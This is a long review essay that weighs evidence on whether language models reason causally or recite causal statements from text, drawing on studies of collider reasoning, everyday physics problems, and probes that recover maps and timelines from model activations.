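Text often states parts of the causal graph outright. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. A scientist might infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can get the same conclusion from an encyclopedia. In their view, language models learn correlations between such statements and the questions people ask about them, and answer by reciting the statements. The title adapts "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase for systems that combine words by probability without understanding them.

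Zečević and colleagues formalise the idea with a model whose variables are causal facts. Let M₁ be a structural causal model of some part of the world. A second model, M₂, is "meta" with respect to M₁ if observing the variables of M₂ is enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁.

They illustrate this with chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate have more laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability 1/2 and, independently, wins many prizes with probability 1/2, while a poor country does neither. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the chocolate-loving ones do. M₂ has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of M₁:

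W = (chocolate ← wealth → prizes)

In M₂ this is an ordinary observation, like a sentence in an article, but it can be used to answer a question about an intervention in the other model. It shows that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, so making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of winning many prizes at 1/4.

One conjecture is that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is repeating a causal fact from its training text, which it learned because reproducing that fact minimised the training error. Such a model would be right only where its sources were right, and it could not extend its knowledge to new cases.

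The chocolate example reveals a gap in this argument, because W contains the graph but not the answer. To work out the answer, a reader must know that changing a variable affects only the variables downstream of it, and must combine this with the overall share of prize-winning countries. A system that could do this for unfamiliar graphs would be doing causal inference from second-hand premises. Most people also learned from others, rather than by measuring, that mountains are cold. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but they regard learning from measurements as understanding and learning from text as mere knowledge. That distinction is harder to test than whether a model can combine causal statements in ways that its training text did not.

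Their own experiments had mixed results. They asked models questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 45 per cent correctly, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50 per cent and Meta's OPT 20 per cent, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75 per cent. GPT-4, tested later, answered all of them correctly, but its training data may have included the questions. It also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". No text could have supplied those answers as facts, so this result does not fit the strict conjecture, even if the general rule for chains is common in text. However, GPT-4 did no better overall than GPT-3 at reconstructing the causal graphs of well-known data sets. All four models are now old, and researchers have since examined the same question in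 newer ones with tests that rename the variables.

Zečević and colleagues concede that they have not proved their conjecture. To do so, they would have to identify the source of the causal facts in the training data and show that reciting them is the best way to reduce the training error, which they consider nearly impossible. Researchers can check part of this when the training text is public. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reports counts of causal statements in Dolma and ROOTS, the datasets used to train the open models OLMo and BLOOM. Correct causal relations appeared more often than incorrect ones, so a system that only repeated the more common claim would often be right.

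Models' sensitivity to wording also supports the sceptics. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, on sentences that named the effect before the cause. Some became much worse at identifying the causal relation, especially when the sentence contained no explicit causal word. A system that relies on familiar phrasing would be strongly affected by this change in word order, even though the causal relation stays the same.

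A model that answers wrongly may still have the correct information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a test with causal questions whose premises contradict common sense. The models' yes-or-no answers followed common sense and were right only about half the time, but a probe could read the correct answer from their activations about 97 per cent of the time. This rules out the simplest version of the parrot account, in which the model has only the familiar association, but it also shows how strongly that association can affect the model's answers.

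### Learning from records of experiments

The main reply to the parrots argument is that text also reports experiments and their results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The hierarchy theorem limits what can be inferred from observations, so it does not apply in the same way to a system trained on records of interventions.

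One experiment tested what a network can learn without acting during training. The network learned only to predict the next action in records of an expert who played optimally in a simulated environment. The environment had five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every round. The player could first set each variable in turn and see how the others changed, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

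In those records D never affected E, even indirectly. The network then played on graphs where the best way to raise E was to change D, or something that acted through D. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than strategies based on correlations did. The network had learned a procedure for finding out whether D affects E, since its training data contained no such effect for it to repeat. In line with the theorem, the procedure worked only if the network could intervene during the test, not just observe.

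When there were ten variables and only five mattered in each round, the network also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations absent from the records.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla could change an object's features to find out which property mattered. The prompt included four worked games in which the answer was always one of two properties, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the answer was the third property, texture in this case, but only when the worked games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

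Explanations had a similar effect on networks trained by imitation. In one set of records, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so it was unclear from the rewards which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape when a different object stood out in each property. Networks trained on explanations about colour or texture chose by that property instead. Language can thus resolve an ambiguity in the other data, much as the causal graph does in the chocolate example.

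These results qualify Pearl's argument that a machine that only optimises some property of its data stays on the rung of association. His argument concerned machines that make no reference to the world outside their data, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide such a reference. They accept that passive learning has limits, and their experiments do not show that ordinary text teaches language models to experiment. The networks learned from tidy records of an ideal experimenter working with small causal graphs, whereas published accounts often omit failed attempts or give only the conclusion. Chinchilla's prompt demonstrated the procedure with worked games that the researchers had selected for good performance on the two familiar properties. A strategy for experimenting is also useful only to a system that can carry out experiments. A model that answers a question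 about a patient from written notes usually can't, so it has to rely on what it learned about the disease in training, which could be a causal model or a collection of remembered statements.

### Maps that may be only correlations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raises a similar objection to evidence from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the approximate locations of cities from Llama-2 models, and concluded that the models had learned world models. Marcus accepts the finding but not the conclusion, because he thinks something in a network can correlate with space or time without representing either. People often mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, so a record of which names occur together will roughly reflect which places are close. He cites studies from 2009 and 2017 that recovered rough geography from text with older techniques, so it matters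 how the Llama-2 results compare with those from static word embeddings.

The map that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered also placed dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on an earlier book, suggested asking the language model how far one of these misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. If the model uses the map, its answer should reflect the city's wrong position. Davis would bet heavily that it won't, and Marcus thinks that a representation nobody can use for further inferences hardly counts as a world model.

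Their demand is reasonable, since a world model is by definition something the system uses. Othello-GPT meets that demand, but it is a small network that has learned only one game. The misplaced cities are weaker evidence against a map than they seem, because the errors could come from the probe rather than the language model. Davis also objects that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees and does not join the ends. But the researchers trained the probe to predict longitude as a single number, so it would have produced a line even if the network represented a globe.

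### Answers that look like explanations

People often infer the hypothesis that would best explain what they observe. Someone who finds footprints by the window and a laptop missing may consider that a friend borrowed it, but will probably infer a burglary. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and it requires comparing how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models reproduce the way people write up such reasoning but do not make the comparison.

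One example used to make this case is a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause. The user has described nothing that favours the battery over the oil. On this account, the model adds the sentence because people who explain things often end by naming the most likely cause. Similarly, a model given text about smoke would predict the word "fire" without inferring that there is a fire, as a person who sees smoke does.

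Floridi and colleagues accept that statistics of this kind are often enough to imitate human causal reasoning, and that the imitation improves as models do. They apply the same argument to reasoning models, because the intermediate steps that GPT-5.1 writes are also predicted tokens. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), however, argues that reasoning models should no longer count as mere stochastic parrots because, unlike parrots, they gain information from their own intermediate text.

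The problem with this argument is that Floridi and colleagues infer what a network computes from the form of its output. Othello-GPT also only predicts tokens, and it does so by keeping track of a board. The conversation about the car is invented, and the failures they describe mainly involve GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute correct answers to similar examples in the training data and errors to a lack of them, which is hard to check without access to the data. Changing the evidence would be a more direct test. If the user adds that the headlights are bright and the starter turns the engine at its normal speed, the battery and the oil are no longer good explanations, and a system that compares explanations should look for another one.

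## The case that models, like people, use partial models and pattern matching

People do not always compare explanations well either. Some researchers think that people mostly reason by relating a situation to familiar ones, with fragments of causal knowledge to help, and that language models do much the same. They reject an assumption usually made in arguments for both world models and causal parrots, which treat human reasoning as the standard. The assumption is that people understand how things work and apply that knowledge, and that a machine either does the same or merely matches patterns.

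Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, point to adults who can define an even number but often mistake numbers such as 798 for odd. The same adults agree that all three-sided polygons are triangles, yet leave out those with three unequal sides when picking triangles from a set of pictures. They know the rules, but their answers also depend on how typical an example looks. On this view, people manage strict reasoning mainly with the help of tools such as written notation, diagrams and language.

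A pattern in this sense can be very abstract. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in various texts with invented words and asked language models to translate the result into English. In an unpublished story, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". The original had "a second chair". The sentence could mean almost anything on its own, but the surrounding text, though also full of invented words, narrowed the possibilities.

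The models could not have copied that translation from a stored sentence, so it counts against the simplest version of the parrot account. However, they often recovered the kind of situation but not the facts. OpenAI's o3 turned a disguised question about eating Dutch breakfast bacon raw into one about the seasoning MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers put the word "Netherlands" back, it wrote about Dutch smoked beef.

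### Everyday problems

If people and models both match patterns, irrelevant details in a problem should affect both in similar ways. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used 433 short problems to test this on 142 people and 46 language models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2, and versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each problem had two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? In another, a painting is north of Ali, who turns around. Is the painting now north or south of Ali? The people and models had to choose the outcome in some versions, and in others they were given the outcome and had to choose the missing cause.

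People chose the right answer 71 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were right in 92 per cent of cases where an action changed an object's state in the expected way, but in only 79 per cent of cases where the action should have left the object unchanged. They had particular trouble with compass directions, scoring 58 per cent when the landmark was a nearby object such as a painting and 64 per cent when it was distant, such as a city, although this difference is small enough that it may be due to chance.

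Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most resembled people's, scored 61 per cent. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question type, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. In 15 of these combinations, it predicted an individual participant's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did. Simple word associations don't fully explain the similarity, which remained across the open models after the researchers controlled for how common each problem's three-word sequences were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, a small early language model.

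Changing a single word could greatly change people's answers. When coffee stood on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 per cent said the stew would get colder. Gemma's answers were even more sensitive to such changes, and followed the human pattern moderately well (a correlation of 0.40).

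Some of these errors may come from reading an odd text sensibly. Writers usually mention a stove for a reason, and stew is more likely than coffee to end up on one. Someone who concludes that Ali is heating the stew has misread the sentence but has not misunderstood heat. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. They also had a second group of participants retry the problems they had got wrong later in the session, and many repeated their errors and defended them in writing. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but a reader who assumed that the stew was on the stove would also have given the same answer twice.

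### Which parts of the network produce the human pattern

Studdiford and Lupyan next examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each problem they wrote some variants that changed only the content, such as "mountain" for "painting", and others that changed the relation and with it the correct answer, such as "south" for "north". They then ran the original problem but replaced one head's activations, h, with its activations on a variant, h′. The effect of the replacement was

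Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with h replaced by h′)

where LD is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Heads with a large Δ for changes of content were "content-sensitive", and heads with a large Δ for changes of relation were "abstraction-sensitive". The network had both kinds.

Switching off the most content-sensitive attention heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect on the resemblance than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across the 15 models that Studdiford and Lupyan analysed this way. They conclude that the models resemble people because of their pattern matching.

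The experiment gives less evidence about how the models get answers right. Suppose a head represents "north of" in the same way for mountains and paintings, and raises the score of the right answer equally for both. If that head were switched off, the model would do worse on both problems, but the painting would still be harder than the mountain, so the correlation with human accuracy would hardly change. The model's own accuracy is therefore a better measure here. Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, but the statistical evidence for this difference was much weaker.

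The strongest models' answers also resembled people's less, because these models avoided common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that such models have learned to choose a suitable level of abstraction for each task, but they did not examine either model's internals. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in that it wrote longer reasoning for problems that people found harder.

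### Two causes of one effect

The stove problems leave readers to supply the causal rules themselves. Another set of experiments stated the rules and asked people and models to apply them to a collider, a causal graph in which two causes have the same effect:

C₁ → E ← C₂

Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that a timer runs a sprinkler on half of all days, whatever the weather. Each wets the lawn nine times out of ten, and nothing else wets it. If the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained rises from 50 to 68 per cent. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance falls back to 52 per cent, because the sprinkler is enough to account for the wet lawn. If the sprinkler did not run, it must have rained. This effect, in which evidence for one cause of a known event makes another cause less likely, is called "explaining away". Someone who reasoned only by association would tend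 to do the opposite and treat the sprinkler as evidence of rain, since both go with wet lawns.

Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, describes such systems with the formula

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Each C is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. With the sprinkler on, the lawn gets wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and 0.9 if it doesn't. Rain and no rain are equally likely beforehand, so the chance of rain is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.9) = 0.52. If dew can also wet the lawn, explaining away is weaker:

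| Assumptions | Chance of rain, sprinkler off | Chance of rain, sprinkler on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, m₁ = m₂ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| b = 0.25, m₁ = m₂ = 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The human answers came from 48 students in a 2017 experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. The students read short accounts of economics, sociology or the weather, for instance that urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause social mobility. They then gave probabilities from 0 to 100 in 11 situations, for example the probability of one cause when the effect was present and the other cause was absent. They were not told b, m or the base rates, so there were no correct probabilities to compare their answers with. The researchers could only check whether answers rose, fell or stayed the same between situations as they should, and whether one set of values fitted all the answers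 from a person or model.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the same questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro treated the presence of one cause as a sign of the other, as an associative reasoner would. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

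The students and the models both rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, and the best models' answers had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students'. But most models did not share two well-known human biases. The students explained away only weakly, by about 10 percentage points. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), which counts different reasoning settings of GPT-5 as separate models, reports that 27 of 30 models explained away and 24 did so more strongly than the students. The students also thought that one cause made the other more likely when they knew nothing about the effect, although the instructions described the causes as independent. Most models gave each cause the same probability whether or not the other was present.

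Some of the difference between the students and the models may come from what they assumed about unmentioned causes rather than how well they reasoned. The fitted values of m minus b were about 0.45 for the students and close to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which treated the stated causes as almost fully determining the effect. In the second row of the table, where m minus b is also 0.45, even perfect reasoning gives a drop of only 21 points. Allowing for unmentioned causes can therefore explain part of the students' weak explaining away, though probably not all of it. It can't explain why they treated independent causes as related, unless they imagined something that influenced both.

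### Irrelevant text and longer reasoning

Dettki, Wu and Rehder also replaced the variables' names with random strings and added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about interest rates in a problem about something else. The random names had little systematic effect, which is hard to explain if models only recall familiar causal statements. The irrelevant sentences did more harm: many models explained away less, and more of them treated the causes as related, though still less strongly than the students had without any distraction. Nobody has tested people on either version, so it is unknown whether models are more or less easily distracted than people.

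Asking models to reason step by step before answering undid much of this damage and helped weaker models most. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with the students' answers rose from 0.34 to 0.85 on the original problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was stable in every version of the task, with or without the extra steps. However, longer reasoning slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, and made Claude 3.5 Haiku more likely to treat the causes as related.

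The two sets of experiments differ in how humanlike the models appear. One reason may be that the collider problems state their causal rules and the stove problems do not. A model that follows stated rules closely will avoid human biases in the collider problems but may still rely on familiar scenes in the stove problems.

### Similar errors, different mechanisms

People and models may make the same mistakes for different reasons. Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted their data with the "mutation sampler", a psychological theory in which people have the correct causal graph but consider only a few possible situations. They start with everything present or everything absent, and change one detail at a time. If they stop early, the causes seem to occur together more often than they should, which produces both human biases. The theory improved the fit for the students and for three of the four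 models, all except GPT-4o. So an error that looks like the result of association could also come from a correct causal model and too little computation, and it may not be possible to tell which from the answers alone.

There is some evidence that models and people reason differently. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compares 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The people used more abstraction, while the models tended to list surface details. Neither the traces nor the recordings show the underlying process directly, and nobody has been able to switch off parts of a person's reasoning as Studdiford and Lupyan did with Gemma's.

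Human errors also do not excuse the same errors in a model. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss one diagnosis in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss the same diagnosis in one case in a hundred, but if they fail on the same cases, both miss it in one case in ten and the second opinion adds nothing. A model with different weaknesses can be more useful as a check, but a model that follows rules closely has its own risks. When one of two listed causes of a symptom has been ruled out, a model that ignores unlisted causes will be far too sure of the other. Dettki notes that the prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes, and that assuming there are none is not always best.

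### What the view predicts

A theory that allows for both partial models and pattern matching could fit almost any mix of right and wrong answers, so it is useful only if it predicts which problems will be hard. It predicts that irrelevant content will help as well as hinder, and that people and models will often struggle with the same versions of a problem. Someone who reliably applied a complete abstract model would find the "coffee" and "stew" versions equally easy. A model that only parroted text would also be sensitive to wording, but it should fail when no text states the answer, even if the problem has a familiar form.

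The view also predicts that knowledge will be easier to use in one direction than in the other. In the stove problem, people readily worked out that soup that had cooled must have been on the table, but often failed to predict that soup on the table would cool. For networks, the view predicts a mixture of general and narrow representations, like the one researchers found in Othello-GPT. It also predicts that a network trained on orbits will learn rules that work locally before it learns a law of gravity.

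The evidence from the strongest models is the least favourable to this view. If the effects of irrelevant content disappear as models improve, human-like pattern matching will describe a stage in their development rather than how they work in general. Results from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may point in that direction, but these models still made errors or were tested on only one simple causal graph, and newer models have since overtaken both. Applying Studdiford and Lupyan's method to problems that the best models still get wrong could help settle the matter by showing whether changing "stew" to "coffee" still changes the answer.

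## Whether maps and timelines read from activations show more than word associations

A map recovered from a language model's activations could mean that the network has learned where places are or, as Marcus argues, only which names occur in similar texts. It could also reflect a partial model that usually puts a place in the right country but locates it poorly within that country. The two most detailed studies used the same names and the same kind of probe but reached different conclusions.

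### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three of people, artworks and news stories. They trained a separate probe for each list. These are the R² values on new names for weighted-sum probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models:

| List | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
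| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose over the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. A more powerful probe barely improved on the weighted sum, reaching 0.926 for places worldwide. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and these did much worse than Llama-2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with two trillion. They think the score for New York was low because the schools, bridges and housing projects on that list are obscure.

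*There is a globe in your LLM*, a blog post, reports a similar experiment on the later Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probe predicted positions in three dimensions, with an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This addresses Davis's complaint that the Llama-2 map had edges, since a probe trained to produce a globe can produce one. However, the test left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them.

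### Country labels instead of coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in their own evidence. Suppose the activations contain a separate on/off feature for each country and nothing else about location. A probe could still draw a good map by using each country's average latitude as the weight of its feature:

predicted latitude = Σ_c (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

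If the network represented only which country each city is in, the probe would learn where the countries are from the coordinates in its own training data. It would then place Lille and Marseille, both French cities, on the same spot.

To test for this, they trained a probe without any places from one country, applied it to that country, and repeated this for the others. A probe that only added up country labels would have no useful weight for the missing one. They did the same with American states, New York's boroughs, and centuries, decades or years. Their measure was "proximity error", the share of names whose predicted positions lie closer to a name's true position than its own prediction does. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for random ones. For Llama-2-70B the averages were:

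| List | Group in the training data | Group held out |
|---|---|---|
| World, by country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States, by state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York, by borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, by century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, by decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines, by year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a century out of the probe's training data hardly changed its error, but leaving out a country more than doubled it. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that features for groupings that cross national borders could produce the same result. For example, a probe that had learned a weight for "Mediterranean" from Spain and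 Greece would put Italian towns in roughly the right area.

### Neurons for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some whose activation tracked location or date without any training on coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They set this activation to a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19…". This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

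They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions got worse. One space neuron mattered most for predicting climate descriptions, such as the code for a tropical savanna. Another mattered for predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there.

These experiments intervene on the neurons, so they show that the network uses them, which the probes could not show. It is less clear what the neurons represent. Changing a neuron that responded to the typical vocabulary of a decade would also change the predicted date, and a neuron that responded to European names would help to predict "Europe". A more informative experiment would change a city's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers about distances changed to match, which is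 close to what Davis asked for.

### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the probes on static word embeddings, so no network processed the names. The vector for "Columbia University" is the average of the vectors for "Columbia" and "University". Three standard sets of word vectors, tested with the original division into training and test names, gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for places worldwide and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz did not analyse the other four lists.

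Averaging words is a crude way to represent a place, because Georgia the country and Georgia the American state get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. The comparison covered 5,984 places and 4,707 people with such a vector:

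| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come within 0.02 of Llama-2's on dates. They have an advantage because Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which a language model must work out from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the names. Barenholtz presents them as proof that associations alone can support most of the probe's performance, not as a fair comparison with the language models.

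The information about location comes from ordinary vocabulary as well as place names. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of western places are closer to American universities. Southern place names are closer to words such as "dengue" and "Mozambican". A probe can add up thousands of these associations to estimate coordinates, even though no single word gives a coordinate.

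Barenholtz also calculated the score of a guesser who knew only each place's country and always gave that country's average position. This guesser reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2-7B. Someone who knew only the century in which each historical figure died would score 1.00 after rounding. A model could therefore reach an R² of 0.9 on these lists without any information about where a place lies within its country. Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country labels was justified, at least as a criticism of R².

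### What the language models add

R² also obscures an advantage of the language models. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh thousands of small errors. Pythia must therefore be closer than the article vectors in most cases but badly wrong more often. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fall within 758 km of the true location. That is still more than the distance from Paris to Marseille, but the article vectors' median error is over three times as large.

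Better placement by country accounts for much of this, so Barenholtz also measured how well each probe ordered places within countries. With each country's average subtracted from both the predictions and the true values, the correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz describes all three as poor.

A further analysis suggests that these correlations understate what the activations contain. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a weighted sum of country labels could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² was about zero because it could no longer distinguish between countries. Yet it ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. This is probably because about 96 per cent of the variation in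 latitude lies between countries, so training a probe on the full activations reduces error most by fitting those differences, even if the order within countries becomes less accurate. Training on the remainder fits the differences within countries instead.

This rules out the simplest country-label account for both models, because country labels alone can't order places within a country. Static word vectors account for part of the remaining signal. When Barenholtz also removed what they could predict, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing an equal amount of random variation. Most of the ordering survived, though a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation within countries. Labels for states and provinces could also produce some of this ordering, in the same way that country labels could produce order across countries.

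The timeline does worse at this scale. Within centuries, Llama-2's correlation for year of death was only 0.13 after removing century labels, and 0.03 after also removing the static vectors' contribution. The activations therefore contain information about a person's era but very little about the order in which people died within it.

### Holding out countries and continents

Barenholtz also held out whole continents, one at a time, with results that look much worse than Gurnee and Tegmark's. Every probe did worse than guessing the mean. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. When the Llama-2 probe was trained without the Americas, its median error in longitude for places there was 152 degrees, almost halfway round the world.

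The two tests differ in what they hold out. If France is missing, the probe can still learn from Belgium, Spain and Switzerland, which share languages, institutions and mentions in text with France. If the Americas are missing, almost nothing in the probe's training data is far west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate. The tests also use different scores. Proximity error can stay low when a prediction is in the right direction but at the wrong distance, as long as few other predictions land closer to the true location, whereas R² falls with every degree of error. The results are therefore consistent with each other. These probes can fill a gap between familiar regions but cannot extend the map beyond them.

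Neither test settles whether the language model has more than word associations. French towns are close to Belgian towns in text as well as geographically, so a model with only associations and one with an internal map would both do moderately well when one country is held out. Barenholtz did not report single-country tests on static vectors, which would show whether Llama-2 does better than those vectors.

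The contrast is clearer for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. Pooled over the periods, the R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors. The article vectors had almost matched Llama-2 on dates when every period was in the training data. Their failure on held-out periods suggests that the language models' activations contain some order between eras that the static vectors lack. But the order is weak. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, while someone who knew the period could guess 1707 every time and never be off by more than 107 years.

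The largest model in this comparison was Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz accepts that larger models may represent finer detail or do better on missing continents, and recommends the static comparison as a routine check.

### Why associations form maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how a map can arise from word counts. They start from the observation that two places, or two dates, occur together in text more often the closer they are. If P(i) is the frequency of word i, and x_i its position in space or time, they assume that

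P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between x_i and x_j)

where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur near each other and C depends only on the distance. Static embeddings compress a table of such association strengths by keeping its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the table depends only on distance around a cycle, these patterns are waves. The vector for month number m is then, up to a constant and a choice of starting point,

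(a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …)

with the a's getting smaller. The first two numbers put the twelve months in a circle in the right order, and the later ones add ripples. Years form an open curve instead of a circle, and places form a curved sheet. A probe that adds up enough of these waves can approximate a straight line, which is what latitude or the year is. The same shapes appear in static embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

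Karkada and colleagues erased all the associations between pairs of months from the Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle. The missing information was also present in the months' associations with other words, such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August. Seasons, and presumably geography, affect the use of so many words that the pattern doesn't depend on any particular set of sentences.

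This also suggests why probes do so badly on a continent left out of their training data. A sum of waves that matches a straight line over the probe's training range may not stay straight outside it. A network could represent the whole Earth in this form and still fail Barenholtz's continent test, so failing the test is not good evidence that the network has no map.

The theory makes the distinction between "a map" and "word associations" less clear-cut, because it says the associations form a map by reflecting the layout of the world. It doesn't fully cover language models, since its proofs concern static embeddings and a language model adjusts its activations to the sentence. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for the months move closer to a perfect circle from layer to layer. Whether a network can calculate with such a map is a separate question,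 and associations between familiar names are less help when a text describes a place that does not exist.

### Rooms and routes described in text

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) probes a model's activations for spatial information, such as the positions of objects. It argues that if relations such as "above" and "below" are opposite directions in the activations, the network's internal geometry matches their meaning. But an average of the word vectors in a sentence containing "above" will also reflect the presence of that word. A harder test would be to probe for relations that the text doesn't state.

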